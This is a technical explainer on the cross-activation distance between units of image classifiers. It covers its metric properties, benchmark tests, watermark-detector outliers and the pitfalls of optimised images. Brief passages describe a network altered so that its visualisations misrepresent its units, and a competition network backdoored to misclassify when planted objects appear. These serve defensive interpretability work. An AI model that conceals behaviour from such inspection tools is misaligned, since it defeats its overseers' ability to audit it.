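The formula includes a square root so that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route between two points. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) proves that √((1 − cos θ)/2), which equals sin(θ/2), satisfies the inequality and that 1 − cos θ does not. For three vectors in a plane, each 10 degrees from the next, 1 − cos θ gives 0.015 for each of the two steps but 0.060 from the first vector to the third. The square-root version gives 0.087 for each step and 0.174 from the first vector to the third.

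Their proof assumes that each object has one fixed vector. The layer-wise form meets this assumption as long as the set of columns stays the same, because a unit's vector is its whole row. In the pairwise form, unit i has a different vector for every partner, so the inequality can fail badly.

The earlier example had a clock unit, a cauliflower unit and a mixed unit that responds to both. We can suppose that half of the mixed unit's images show clocks and half cauliflower.

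| Images for | Clock unit | Cauliflower unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock unit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cauliflower unit | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed unit | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The pairwise distance is 0.160 from the clock unit to the mixed unit and 0.160 from the mixed unit to the cauliflower unit. The direct distance from clock to cauliflower is 0.707, more than twice the sum of those two steps, which violates the triangle inequality. With whole rows, the two steps are 0.259 each and the direct distance is 0.500, so the inequality holds.

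This matters when a researcher passes the distances to other software. Some methods for finding neighbours or forming clusters save time by using the triangle inequality to skip comparisons. Pairwise distances can violate that inequality, so these methods may miss a true neighbour. A clustering method that links each unit to its nearest neighbour could also group clocks with cauliflower. The layer-wise form satisfies the triangle inequality, but it doesn't rule out this grouping, because the mixed unit is still halfway between the other two.

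Even the layer-wise form is not quite a true distance between units, because two different units are at distance 0 if their rows are exactly proportional. Such units may still respond differently to images that were not optimised.

### Examples from ResNet18

Bykov and colleagues illustrate the pairwise form on ResNet18's output layer, where the class names show what each unit is supposed to detect. On natural top images with standardised activations, the distance from the husky logit is close to 0 for the malamute logit and about 0.707 for the aircraft carrier logit. Samoyed (a white dog breed) and tiger cat fall in between, with Samoyed closer to husky. Because the activations are standardised, a distance of 0.707 means that each logit responds to the other's top images at roughly its average level.

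Bykov and colleagues chose the four classes by hand to range from similar to dissimilar, so the result shows how the measure works but doesn't test it.

Bykov and colleagues found a small distance between the "fountain" and "fireboat" logits, although few people would group a fountain with a boat. They suggest that the shared feature may be a jet of water. They also found "steam locomotive" close to "volcano", possibly because of the clouds of smoke. The distance depends on what activates the logits, which need not match how people classify the objects.

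"Broom" and "safe" are close for a worse reason. Bykov and colleagues found that the photographs that strongly excite both logits share a watermark. The distance alone does not distinguish a shared watermark from a shared water jet. But each entry in the matrix comes from a small, known set of images, so a person can open the ones that excite both units and see what they share. A correlation over 50,000 photographs is harder to trace. For inner channels, which have no class names, inspecting the images is often the only way to find out what a small distance means.

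### Computing cost

Making the images takes almost all the compute. A layer of k units needs n × k optimisations of m steps each, and every step requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient. Filling in the matrix then takes one forward pass per image, because a single pass gives the activations of all k units. With 500 steps per image, this adds well under 1% to the compute used for optimisation.

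Bykov and colleagues' published settings give an idea of the totals:

| Network and layer | Units | Images per unit | Steps per image | Gradient steps | Final forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, output | 1,000 | 3 | 500 | 1.50 million | 3,000 |
| ResNet18, average pooling | 512 | 5 | 500 | 1.28 million | 2,560 |
| DenseNet121, last feature layer | 1,024 | 5 | 150 | 0.77 million | 5,120 |
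| MobileNetV2, last feature layer | 1,280 | 5 | 500 | 3.20 million | 6,400 |
| CLIP ResNet50, layer 4 | 2,048 | 3 | 512 | 3.15 million | 6,144 |

They ran most of these experiments on a rented cloud notebook with one GPU, and cut the optimisation for DenseNet121 to 150 steps per image to save time. The optimisations are independent, so a program can batch many images or spread them over several machines.

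The cross-activation matrix for the 2,048 channels of CLIP's layer 4 is small, with about 4.2 million entries that yield about 2.1 million distances. The matrix of active and inactive neurons in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* also covers 2,048 neurons but has around four billion entries, because it has a column for every input sample.

Using photographs, when they are available, takes much less computation than optimising images. Finding natural top images in the ImageNet validation set takes 50,000 forward passes and no gradients, and the same passes supply the means and standard deviations for standardising. With optimised images, adding a row to the matrix requires n new optimisations, while adding a column requires only forward passes. A researcher investigating a single suspicious unit can therefore optimise images for that unit alone, see which others respond, and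 then optimise images for those few to get the pairwise distances.

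## What the distance recovers in tests and in use

A distance between two units is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for most units. Bykov and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on output units, whose class names show what each one should detect. They compared the Extreme-Activation distance between outputs with the distance between the meanings of their class names. In another test, they trained a network with ten outputs that clearly did not belong with the rest and checked whether the distance distinguished them. They also applied the distance to hidden layers, whose units have no class names. The tests date from 2023 and use networks available then, from the 2012 classifier AlexNet to the early vision transformers ViT and BEiT.

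### Agreement with the meanings of class names

Each ImageNet class corresponds to an entry in WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy, with specific ones such as "husky" below general ones such as "dog" and "animal". Bykov and colleagues calculated three distances from it:

- The shortest-path distance is the number of links, l, on the shortest route between two concepts.
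- The Leacock–Chodorow distance is log((l + 1)/2T) − log(1/2T), where T is the depth of the hierarchy. T cancels out, which leaves log(l + 1).
- The Wu–Palmer distance is 1 − 2h/(h₁ + h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the depths of the two concepts and h is the depth of the most specific category that contains both.

In an example with invented depths, two dog breeds at depth 12 whose deepest shared category is at depth 11 have a Wu–Palmer distance of 1 − 22/24 = 0.08. A breed at depth 12 and a vehicle at depth 8 whose deepest shared category is at depth 4 have a distance of 1 − 8/20 = 0.60.

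The fourth distance comes from Word2Vec, a model that gives each word a vector based on the words that usually appear near it in text. Bykov and colleagues put the angle between two names' vectors into the same formula they use for units. They averaged the results over all four distances. Three of the four come from the WordNet hierarchy, and two of those depend only on path length, so the average mostly measures agreement with WordNet.

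The study used the Mantel test, which is common in ecology, to compare a table of unit distances with a table of word distances. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs. The test lists both distances for every pair and computes the correlation between the two lists. The pairs are not independent, because each class appears in 999 of them, so an ordinary significance calculation, which assumes independence, would be wrong. The Mantel test instead shuffles the class labels of one table, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Every result in the study had a p-value below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the strength of the agreement has to be judged from the correlations themselves.

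Bykov and colleagues tested eight networks trained on ImageNet and eight trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They compared the Extreme-Activation distance with three standard measures that use every image in a dataset. Two are response correlations, Pearson, which is computed from activations, and Spearman, which is computed from their ranks. The third, a version of the Minkowski distance, adds up the absolute differences between two units' standardised activations.

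| Distance between outputs | Mean correlation, ImageNet | Mean correlation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Extreme-Activation, photographs, pairwise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Extreme-Activation, photographs, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Extreme-Activation, optimised images, pairwise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Extreme-Activation, optimised images, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

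Bykov and colleagues describe the version with optimised images as "on par" with the measures that need data. This is fair for the layer-wise form on ImageNet, which equals Spearman and comes close to Pearson, but too generous for the pairwise form. On CIFAR-100, both forms are clearly behind. Among the 16 individual networks, the layer-wise form beat Pearson only for the ImageNet versions of BEiT and MobileNetV2, and it never beat the layer-wise distance computed from photographs. Using optimised images therefore gives somewhat less agreement with word meanings, which may be acceptable when no photographs are available.

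The layer-wise form did better than the pairwise form in 14 of the 16 networks, tied in one and did worse in one. Differences between networks were larger than differences between measures. With optimised images, the layer-wise correlation ranged from 0.16 for ShuffleNetV2 to 0.53 for ViT, both trained on ImageNet. The Pearson figures for these two networks were similar (0.21 and 0.54), so most of that spread must come from the networks themselves. But the two measures ranked BEiT and DenseNet161 in opposite order. The layer-wise distance scored 0.47 for BEiT and 0.39 for DenseNet161, and Pearson scored 0.36 and 0.47.

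One of the 16 results is not an independent test. Bykov and colleagues chose the number of images and optimisation steps by trying different values on the ImageNet version of ResNet18 and comparing the results with the same four word distances. They then used those settings everywhere.

Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would not score 1, so none of the correlations has an obvious maximum. Zebras and lionfish are far apart in WordNet, as a mammal and a fish, but both have bold stripes. Bykov and colleagues found that the "zebra" and "lionfish" outputs of ResNet18 respond to each other's natural top images, and the stripes seem to be the reason. This sensible result counts as an error in the word test. Earlier studies that they cite found that classes with related meanings tend to look alike, so the test is still informative on average. But Bykov and colleagues advise against making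 agreement with word distances the goal of a new measure, because a network may reasonably group things differently from people.

### Why photographs scored higher

The photographs had two advantages in this comparison. Bykov and colleagues used 50 photographs for each output but only three optimised images, and they standardised the activations only for the photographs. Adding more optimised images had helped little in tuning, so standardisation may matter more than the number of images. They do not report results for optimised images with standardised activations, which would help show how much of the gap comes from the images themselves.

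The method of selecting photographs may also have helped. In tuning runs, taking the strongest photograph from each block of 50 gave the best agreement with word distances, and the main test used blocks of 200. One photograph in a thousand in the ImageNet validation set shows a husky, so a random block of 200 has about an 18% chance of containing one. The strongest photograph for the husky output will usually show something else, most likely another dog. Such photographs place the husky output close to the outputs for other breeds, which increases agreement with WordNet. This can't be the whole explanation, because the photographs had an even larger lead in CIFAR-100, where a block of 200 contains two images of each class on average.

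Bykov and colleagues also compared the pairwise distances computed from photographs with those computed from optimised images, using 50 images of each kind per output. Across all 499,500 pairs of ResNet18's outputs, the root-mean-square difference between the two versions shrank as the number of optimisation steps increased. For any number of steps, it was smallest when the photographs came from large blocks, which yield the most extreme examples. So optimised images behave most like photographs that excite a unit very strongly, whereas the photographs that agreed best with word meanings came from small blocks and excited it less. This difference may explain part of the gap in the table.

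The average difference between the two versions could be small even if they disagreed about the few hundred close pairs that a researcher would want to look at. Most pairs among a thousand classes are unrelated, and both versions should assign them distances near 0.707. Comparing each unit's ten nearest neighbours under the two versions would be a better check.

### Finding ten digits among 200 other classes

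For the second test, Bykov and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet and MNIST together. Its 210 outputs covered Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes of small photographs and MNIST's ten handwritten digits. They computed the distances between all the outputs and gave only those distances to five outlier detectors, which score how far each output departs from the rest.

The detectors define outliers differently. An angle-based detector uses the directions from one point to all the others, which vary little when the point lies far from the rest. Feature bagging combines the results of running a detector on random subsets of the coordinates. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the others. The Local Outlier Factor compares the density around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A one-class support vector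 machine draws a boundary around most of the data.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen digit output gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen Tiny ImageNet output. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the table, "photographs" means the images in the two datasets, including the digits.

| Outlier detector | Pearson | Photographs, pairwise | Photographs, layer-wise | Optimised, pairwise | Optimised, layer-wise |
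|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Feature bagging | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One-class support vector machine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The Minkowski distance averaged 0.80 and the Spearman distance 0.71. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Extreme-Activation distances are generally better at this task. This holds for three of the four versions, but the fourth, the layer-wise distance from optimised images, scored 0.76, which is worse than Pearson and Minkowski.

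The choice of detector matters at least as much as the choice of distance. With the Local Outlier Factor, the pairwise distance from optimised images was perfect and Pearson was barely better than guessing. With the one-class support vector machine, both were perfect. A researcher with an unfamiliar network can't know in advance which detector will suit it, so the mean across the five detectors is perhaps the fairest single figure. However, a different set of five could have produced a different ranking.

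The layer-wise form did better than the pairwise form in the test with word meanings and worse in this one. Comparing whole rows helps reconstruct a hierarchy of concepts, but it may make an odd unit look less odd if its images excite many ordinary units.

The task was also fairly easy, because white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs, and the optimised images for the digit outputs were visibly different as well. Bykov and colleagues repeated the outlier detection 100 times with different random seeds, but they report only one trained network, so the repeats do not measure how much the result would vary between networks. With optimised images, part of the separation could come from scale, because outputs trained on simple digits might have a different typical range of raw activations from outputs trained on photographs.

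### Maps and outliers in hidden layers

Units in a hidden layer have no class names, so the distances have to be useful without them. Bykov and colleagues mapped each layer with UMAP, a program that places items on a flat page and keeps those separated by small distances close together. As a trial run, they mapped the thousand outputs of ResNet18 and coloured each point by its broad WordNet category. Points of the same colour formed visible clusters. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances, so a map shows which units belong near each other more reliably than how far apart two clusters are.

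Bykov and colleagues then looked for outliers with the Local Outlier Factor, computed from the layer-wise distances. For ResNet18, they compared each unit with its 20 nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the unit's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours, and a higher score means they are emptier. The user decides what share of the layer to flag. The researchers then looked at the optimised images for the flagged units.

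| Network and layer | Units | Share flagged | Outliers | Text detectors identified among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, average pooling | 512 | 1% | 6 | 154 |
| MobileNetV2, last feature layer | 1,280 | 1% | 13 | 397, 484, 806, 1131 |
| DenseNet121, last feature layer | 1,024 | 1% | 10 | 768 |
| DenseNet121, looser threshold | 1,024 | 3.5% | 35 | 768, 427 |
| CLIP ResNet50, layer 4 | 2,048 | 0.25% | 6 | None |

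The optimised images for unit 154 of ResNet18 contain shapes that resemble Chinese characters. To test this impression, Bykov and colleagues stamped seven random common Chinese characters at a random position on a copy of each of 998 ImageNet pictures. They used random strings so that a unit could not score well by recognising a particular word. Unit 154 separated the stamped copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Six units drawn at random from 512 would include the top one only about 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that the outlier search found something real.

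The units closest to unit 154 also responded to the characters. Bykov and colleagues looked through a million ImageNet training photographs and found Chinese watermarks in some of the photographs that excited this group most. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so the network had probably learned them because they appear more often in some classes than in others. The group's optimised images also indicated which classes were affected. The whole network mostly classified these images as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom", and images optimised for those outputs contained similar character shapes.

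In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 outliers had character-like patterns, and the watermark-sensitive units formed a distinct cluster on the map. In DenseNet121, flagging 1% of the layer caught unit 768, which detects Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues had to flag 3.5% to catch unit 427, which detects Latin text. This meant inspecting 35 units instead of ten, and the scores themselves provide no cutoff.

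Bykov and colleagues then continued training all of DenseNet121's weights on CheXpert, a dataset of about 224,000 chest X-rays. After this fine-tuning, unit 427's AUC for Latin text fell from 0.84 to 0.81, and units 427 and 768 remained outliers. This matters because hospitals and companies often start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and X-rays often carry printed letters. But the test used watermarked ImageNet pictures, so it shows that the fine-tuned network still contains a text detector, not whether its diagnoses depend on text.

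At the 1% setting, Bykov and colleagues found 29 outliers in the three ImageNet networks and identified six of them as text detectors. The other 23 may detect rare but legitimate features, or something undesirable that nobody recognised. In the CLIP network, the strongest outlier, unit 1865, responds to white images and backgrounds, which is unusual for such a late layer but not obviously harmful. Bykov and colleagues could not conclude that any of the other five CLIP outliers were undesirable, because these units seemed to detect rare but natural concepts.

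The map of the CLIP layer was more revealing than its outliers. Bykov and colleagues inspected clusters by hand and found groups of units for reptiles (14 units), Asian regions (14), explicit or pornographic content (5), money and finance (3), and fish or aquariums (2). Units for India, China and Japan lay close together. A company deploying the model would probably most want to know about the group for explicit content, and none of that group's units was among the outliers.

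### When many units share the fault

An outlier search relies on the fault being rare. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that if an undesirable feature affects many units, those units no longer stand out. For example, suppose the Local Outlier Factor compares each unit with its 20 nearest neighbours, and 30 similar watermark detectors sit close together. Each detector's neighbours can then all be other watermark detectors with equally crowded surroundings, so all 30 get an ordinary score.

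ImageNet watermarks may be common enough for this to happen. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 ImageNet networks with stamped pictures, without computing any distance between units. Nearly all the networks had outputs sensitive to Chinese characters, and in GoogLeNet as many as 285 of the 1,000 outputs were. The number depends heavily on the threshold. A related study that counted only outputs with an AUC above 0.9 found 21 in the same network.

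Bykov, Müller and Höhne also found that the classes "broom", "safe", "monitor" and "apron" depend on watermarks, which supports the earlier finding that watermarks link "broom" and "safe". In contrast, the outputs most sensitive to Latin letters belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable cue. A Latin text detector such as unit 427 may therefore be legitimate in an ImageNet classifier and become a problem only when someone reuses the network for X-rays.

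The study also found several units in ResNet18's last hidden layer with scores above 0.95. These scores count suppression by a watermark as well as excitation, so they aren't directly comparable with unit 154's 0.94. The high scores still suggest that the outlier search led to only some of the units that react strongly to watermarks.

Once someone suspects a particular fault, such as sensitivity to watermarks, adding watermarks to ordinary pictures is a simpler and more complete test than the distance. It also leads directly to a remedy, which is to leave out the most sensitive units. Bykov, Müller and Höhne used the hidden layers of DenseNet161 to train a new classifier on Caltech-256, another set of labelled photographs. Leaving out the 0.5% of units most sensitive to watermarks greatly reduced the classifier's dependence on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect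 on accuracy. The distance is more useful earlier, when nobody yet knows to test for watermarks.

Results on medical images are similarly mixed. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied the distance to a ResNet50 that detects melanoma in photographs of skin, apparently using real images instead of optimised ones. On the resulting map, they identified outlying units that respond to rulers and to white hair. Rulers often appear next to malignant lesions in this dataset, so a network can use them as a shortcut. The researchers also mapped the units by how much each contributes to the prediction, and there they found rulers again and a bluish tint.

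They warn, however, that dominant faults may not show up clearly as outliers. Two examples are the timestamp they deliberately added to images of diseased digestive tracts and the extra brightness they gave some chest X-rays. The extra brightness was hard to see on a map of units but easy to find by grouping the explanations for individual predictions. They add that even when a unit does stand out, a medical expert may have to decide whether it represents a shortcut or a valid sign that the network rarely needs.

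### Looking for suspicious pairs

The distance can also be used to find pairs of output units that the network treats as similar although their names have little to do with each other. *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis* (Bykov, Kopf and Höhne, 2023) looks for this disagreement with word meanings, which the earlier test counted as an error. It uses the pairwise distance with ten natural top images per output and the Wu–Palmer distance between class names. Because the two distances have different scales, the method converts each into a percentile among all pairs, from 0 to 1, and subtracts the unit percentile from the word percentile. If two outputs are closer than 99% of pairs but their names are further apart than 80% of pairs, the contrast score is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79.

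The test used outputs already known to be highly sensitive to Chinese watermarks, 21 in GoogLeNet and 22 in DenseNet161. These form 210 and 231 pairs, out of 499,500 in each network. Only pairs among the closest 2.5% were kept, and these were ranked by contrast score. The top 10,000 contained 52 of the known pairs in GoogLeNet and 42 in DenseNet161. A random selection of that size would contain about four or five, so the ranking found roughly ten times as many as chance. It still missed at least three-quarters of the known pairs, and in DenseNet161 none of them appeared in the top 1,000, which is about as many as a person could reasonably inspect. Other pairs near the top may also have had faults, but only the watermark pairs were known beforehand.

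Bykov, Kopf and Höhne inspected 1,000 high-contrast pairs in DenseNet161, all from the closest 1%. They attributed 32% of the similarities to objects that often appear together, such as a plate and a crab, 12.3% to shared backgrounds such as snow, and 2.6% to an unnatural shared factor such as a watermark. Much of the remainder involved real visual resemblance. For example, the outputs for "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" both respond to black-and-white patterns. Only a small share of the surprising pairs pointed to an artefact, and someone had to look at the images to identify them.

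The search found links that had been unknown. The "diaper" and "rocking chair" outputs were close because photographs in both classes often include small children. When the researchers pasted a child onto a picture of a rocking chair, the network's prediction shifted towards "rocking chair", which confirms that the child matters. The output for "reel" was close to that for "coho", a kind of salmon, and the network gave a fish label with high confidence to a picture of a fisherman with no fish in it. Tests like these show more than the distance does, because they change one thing in the picture and measure the effect on the prediction.

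The same study computed a distance matrix for each of 78 ImageNet networks and compared it with an ideal matrix in which every pair of outputs is unrelated, at a distance of 0.707. More accurate networks tended to be closer to this ideal, which the researchers interpret as better separation between classes. This trend does not necessarily mean that accurate networks rely less on shortcuts, since a network that stopped treating huskies and malamutes as similar would also move closer to the ideal.

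### A test with a planted connection

A stronger test would plant a known connection between two units and check whether the measure detects it. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari did this in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) with a measure closely related to cross-activation. Their method starts from a real photograph rather than noise and edits it to lower one classifier's output, using an image generator to keep the result realistic. It then runs other classifiers on the edited photograph. The score is the change in another classifier's output divided by the change in the first one's. A score of 1 means both fell equally, 0 means the other did not change, and −1 means it rose by as much as the first fell.

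One test used a faulty smile detector, built by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to the output of a "smiling" classifier. On an example photograph, edits made for the original smile detector left the eyebrow classifier's score almost unchanged, at 0.01. Edits made for the faulty detector visibly altered the eyebrows and raised the score to 0.97.

In the unmodified classifiers, Cohen and colleagues also found cases where their score disagreed with ordinary correlation. The attributes "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but edits made for one barely affected the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated, but the edits had a strong effect. This supports the idea behind cross-activation, that images made for one unit can reveal shared features that correlation over photographs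 misses. But their images stay close to real faces, unlike optimised images, and their score is not the Extreme-Activation distance.

The same kind of test would work for hidden units and needs no class names. A researcher could add a known fraction of one unit's activation to another's, optimise new images for the mixture, and measure how far the distance between the two falls. Repeating this with smaller and smaller fractions would show the weakest shared feature that the distance can detect.

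## Errors that come from using artificial images

A planted connection shows whether cross-activation misses a similarity that exists. The opposite error is also possible, because a unit may respond to an artificial image for reasons that never arise with photographs. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

1. Optimised images differ systematically from photographs.
2. Training adjusted the network's weights only on photographs, so it did little to settle how a unit responds to very different images.
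3. A unit can therefore respond strongly to another unit's optimised image because of something that photographs never contain.
4. This happens often enough, and strongly enough, to change which units appear similar.

Such responses are possible because of how training works. Experiments are needed to determine whether optimised images really are that different and whether the difference changes the distances.

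Optimised images are easy to distinguish from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a small network to tell the two apart. It classified 99.49% of the test images correctly, although the optimised ones came from units that had supplied no training images. The effect of this difference on the distances is harder to establish, and most of the evidence is indirect.

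### How a network processes the two kinds of image

If an image optimised for the "cat" output shows how a network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same inner units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each class output, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. At each of 138 layers and sub-layers, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations that two images produced. They sampled the possible pairs because comparing all the validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years.

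On the similarity scale used here, 1 is the average for two photographs from the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs from different classes. For roughly the first two-thirds of the network, optimised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class. In those layers, an image optimised for "cat" was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza is. The score rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity both showed this pattern.

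Unfamiliar photographs did not produce the same effect. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the photograph comparisons with ImageNet-V2, a newer collection on which standard models are 10 to 15% less accurate, and with NINCO, which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were still much more alike than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph of its class. Either unfamiliarity is not the cause, or optimised images are far less familiar than NINCO's photographs.

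This is strong evidence that InceptionV1 processes the two kinds of image differently, but it doesn't measure the error in a cross-activation matrix. The researchers optimised images for outputs and looked at the layers before them, whereas cross-activation usually compares units within one layer. The result is mildly reassuring for logits. A rank correlation over a thousand outputs hardly depends on the one being maximised, so the rise near the end of the network suggests that the other outputs also respond in a fairly natural order. Middle layers are more of a concern and need a separate test with images optimised for their own units.

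One could adapt the same design for that purpose, though this is a proposal, not published practice. For each unit, a researcher would correlate the whole layer's responses to the optimised images with its responses to the natural images that activate the unit most. They would then rescale the correlations so that 1 matches the correlation between two separate sets of top natural images for the same unit, and 0 matches the correlation between top natural images for different units. Cross-activation on optimised images would be poorly suited to a layer with scores near 0.

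### What a unit's maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also considered what optimised images could reveal in principle. They asked whether someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, could predict the unit's activation on a new image.

Two functions of one variable can have the same minimum and maximum but differ widely in between. Suppose both are 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily. The second starts climbing immediately, reaches 10 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, the first is 0 and the second is 10. The safest guess from the two extremes is 5, which can be wrong by half the range, and the researchers proved that no method using only those extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

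The proof covers neural networks, including trained ones, and functions that never decrease. For these, knowing the extremes doesn't guarantee being able to tell whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A known limit on how quickly the function can change helps with this easier question, but only if the limit is strict. Among the kinds of function considered, exact prediction is possible only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

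The theorem concerns the worst case, and the units in a real network may be much easier to predict than the worst possible function. So the theorem is compatible with the finding that people who have seen optimised images can often pick which of two photographs excites a channel. It also doesn't invalidate the entries of a cross-activation matrix, because the program measures each response instead of predicting it. The theorem matters when someone treats a small distance between two features as a guarantee that they will respond similarly to untested photographs.

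Photographs have a similar limitation. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) points out that two models can behave identically on a test set and still differ on the next input. Neither artificial images nor photographs can show how a unit will respond to every input, so the practical question is which errors are likely.

Deliberate tampering is a separate risk. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images misrepresent what its units respond to, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

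### Attempts to make the images more natural

Geirhos and colleagues regularised their images, which still failed the comparison in most layers. This weakens the usual reply that researchers don't use unconstrained images. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for instance, uses the same kind of regularisation, applying the random transformations from *Feature Visualization* to make its images statistically closer to natural ones.

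Regularisation can also introduce errors. According to an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, researchers adjust the settings until the images make sense to people, which moves the images away from what most excites the unit. Nobody has proved that the high-frequency patterns removed by regularisation are absent from photographs. If two units both rely on such a pattern, removing it could make them look unrelated.

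Tagade and Rumbelow tried to choose the regularisation by its effect on activations inside the network. Their method, Prototype Generation, starts from an image for which the network gives all classes roughly equal probability and adjusts the pixels directly, without the Fourier representation. It penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and applies random scaling, rotation and shifts. The researchers tried 125 combinations of these transformations on the "goldfish" class and kept the one whose image produced activations most like the average for 100 goldfish photographs.

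They then tested 11 other classes in ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation with the average activations for photographs of the class.

| Image | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three example classes in ResNet-18, the prototypes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54, a large improvement over the 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31 for images from a standard implementation of the older *Feature Visualization* method. The older method's images all scored below the 0.41 average for photographs of the wrong class, which supports the findings of Geirhos and colleagues in a second network.

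Prototypes scored higher than real photographs, but this is less impressive because each photograph has its own background and pose, which lower its correlation with an average. An image that contains only typical features of the class can match the average better than any photograph does, without being processed like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images with each other, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their settings using the same kind of score they later reported, although on a different class.

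The researchers' evidence concerns only class logits. Their settings include rotations of up to 180 degrees, which is far too much for curve detectors that differ only in orientation. A hidden layer would need its own settings, and choosing them by this method requires photographs. They acknowledge that the method does not address altered networks and that they cannot prove it will always be informative.

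One of their tests did connect the optimised images to behaviour on photographs. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while the "mortarboard" prototype contained only a faint one. From this difference, the researchers correctly predicted that ResNet-18 would confuse a mortarboard with a gown when a face was present. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability for "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

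A later competition tested whether the method could find features that the organisers had planted. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to give a wrong answer when certain objects appear. Tagade and Rumbelow had found that simply maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features behind strong natural ones, so they changed the objective and added a term for diversity. They identified three of the four secret objects, while two of the other four entries identified all four. For cross-activation, this means that an image can be quite natural and still leave out a weaker feature that two units share.

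In 2025, Görgün and colleagues found repetitive patterns and irrelevant features in images from both the Fourier method and MACO, including on large vision transformers, which suggests that the problem persists in newer networks. Their own method, VITAL, matches the activations of real images and so should do well on a test of natural processing. However, it is slow, with a reported time of two to three minutes per image for an inner unit. Making three images for each of MobileNetV2's 1,280 channels, one at a time, would take 128 to 192 hours.

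The most relevant evidence for cross-activation comes from Bykov and colleagues, who computed angles for ResNet18's logits from both optimised images and photographs. The two sets of angles roughly agreed on average, but individual pairs can still be wrong.

### Artefacts common to all the images

If the optimisation procedure leaves the same pattern in every image, units that respond to the pattern will respond to every image. Suppose two unrelated units each give 10 on their own images and 0 on the other's, so their distance is 0.707. If a faint checkerboard raises each zero to 4, the rows become (10, 4) and (4, 10), and the pairwise distance falls to 0.394. The layer-wise distance falls much further. In a layer of 1,000 such units, it drops to 0.033 between any two, because both rows now have a 4 in 998 of their 1,000 coordinates.

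In the matrix, this error appears as a lack of entries near zero. Many columns have a high baseline that varies little from row to row, even for units that should have nothing in common. Standardising on photographs doesn't remove the baseline, because the photographs don't contain the artefact. Subtracting each column's mean over the rows removes most of the baseline in a large layer, but it also removes the response to any real feature that many of the images contain.

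Bladon and Bent used five images of random noise as controls to set a baseline for each brain region. Relative to this baseline, the image optimised for the visual area V3 raised the predicted response in MT, a motion-sensitive area, by 0.210. The V3 image produced a response of 0.000 in MT and noise produced −0.210, so without the controls the image would have appeared to have no effect.

The images optimised for each of the seven regions all produced a positive response in V4, from 0.087 to 0.292, while noise produced about 0.044. V4 might be responding to an artefact in all the optimised images, or to the curves and fragments of shapes that most pictures contain. Random noise contains neither, so comparing the images with noise cannot show which explanation is correct.

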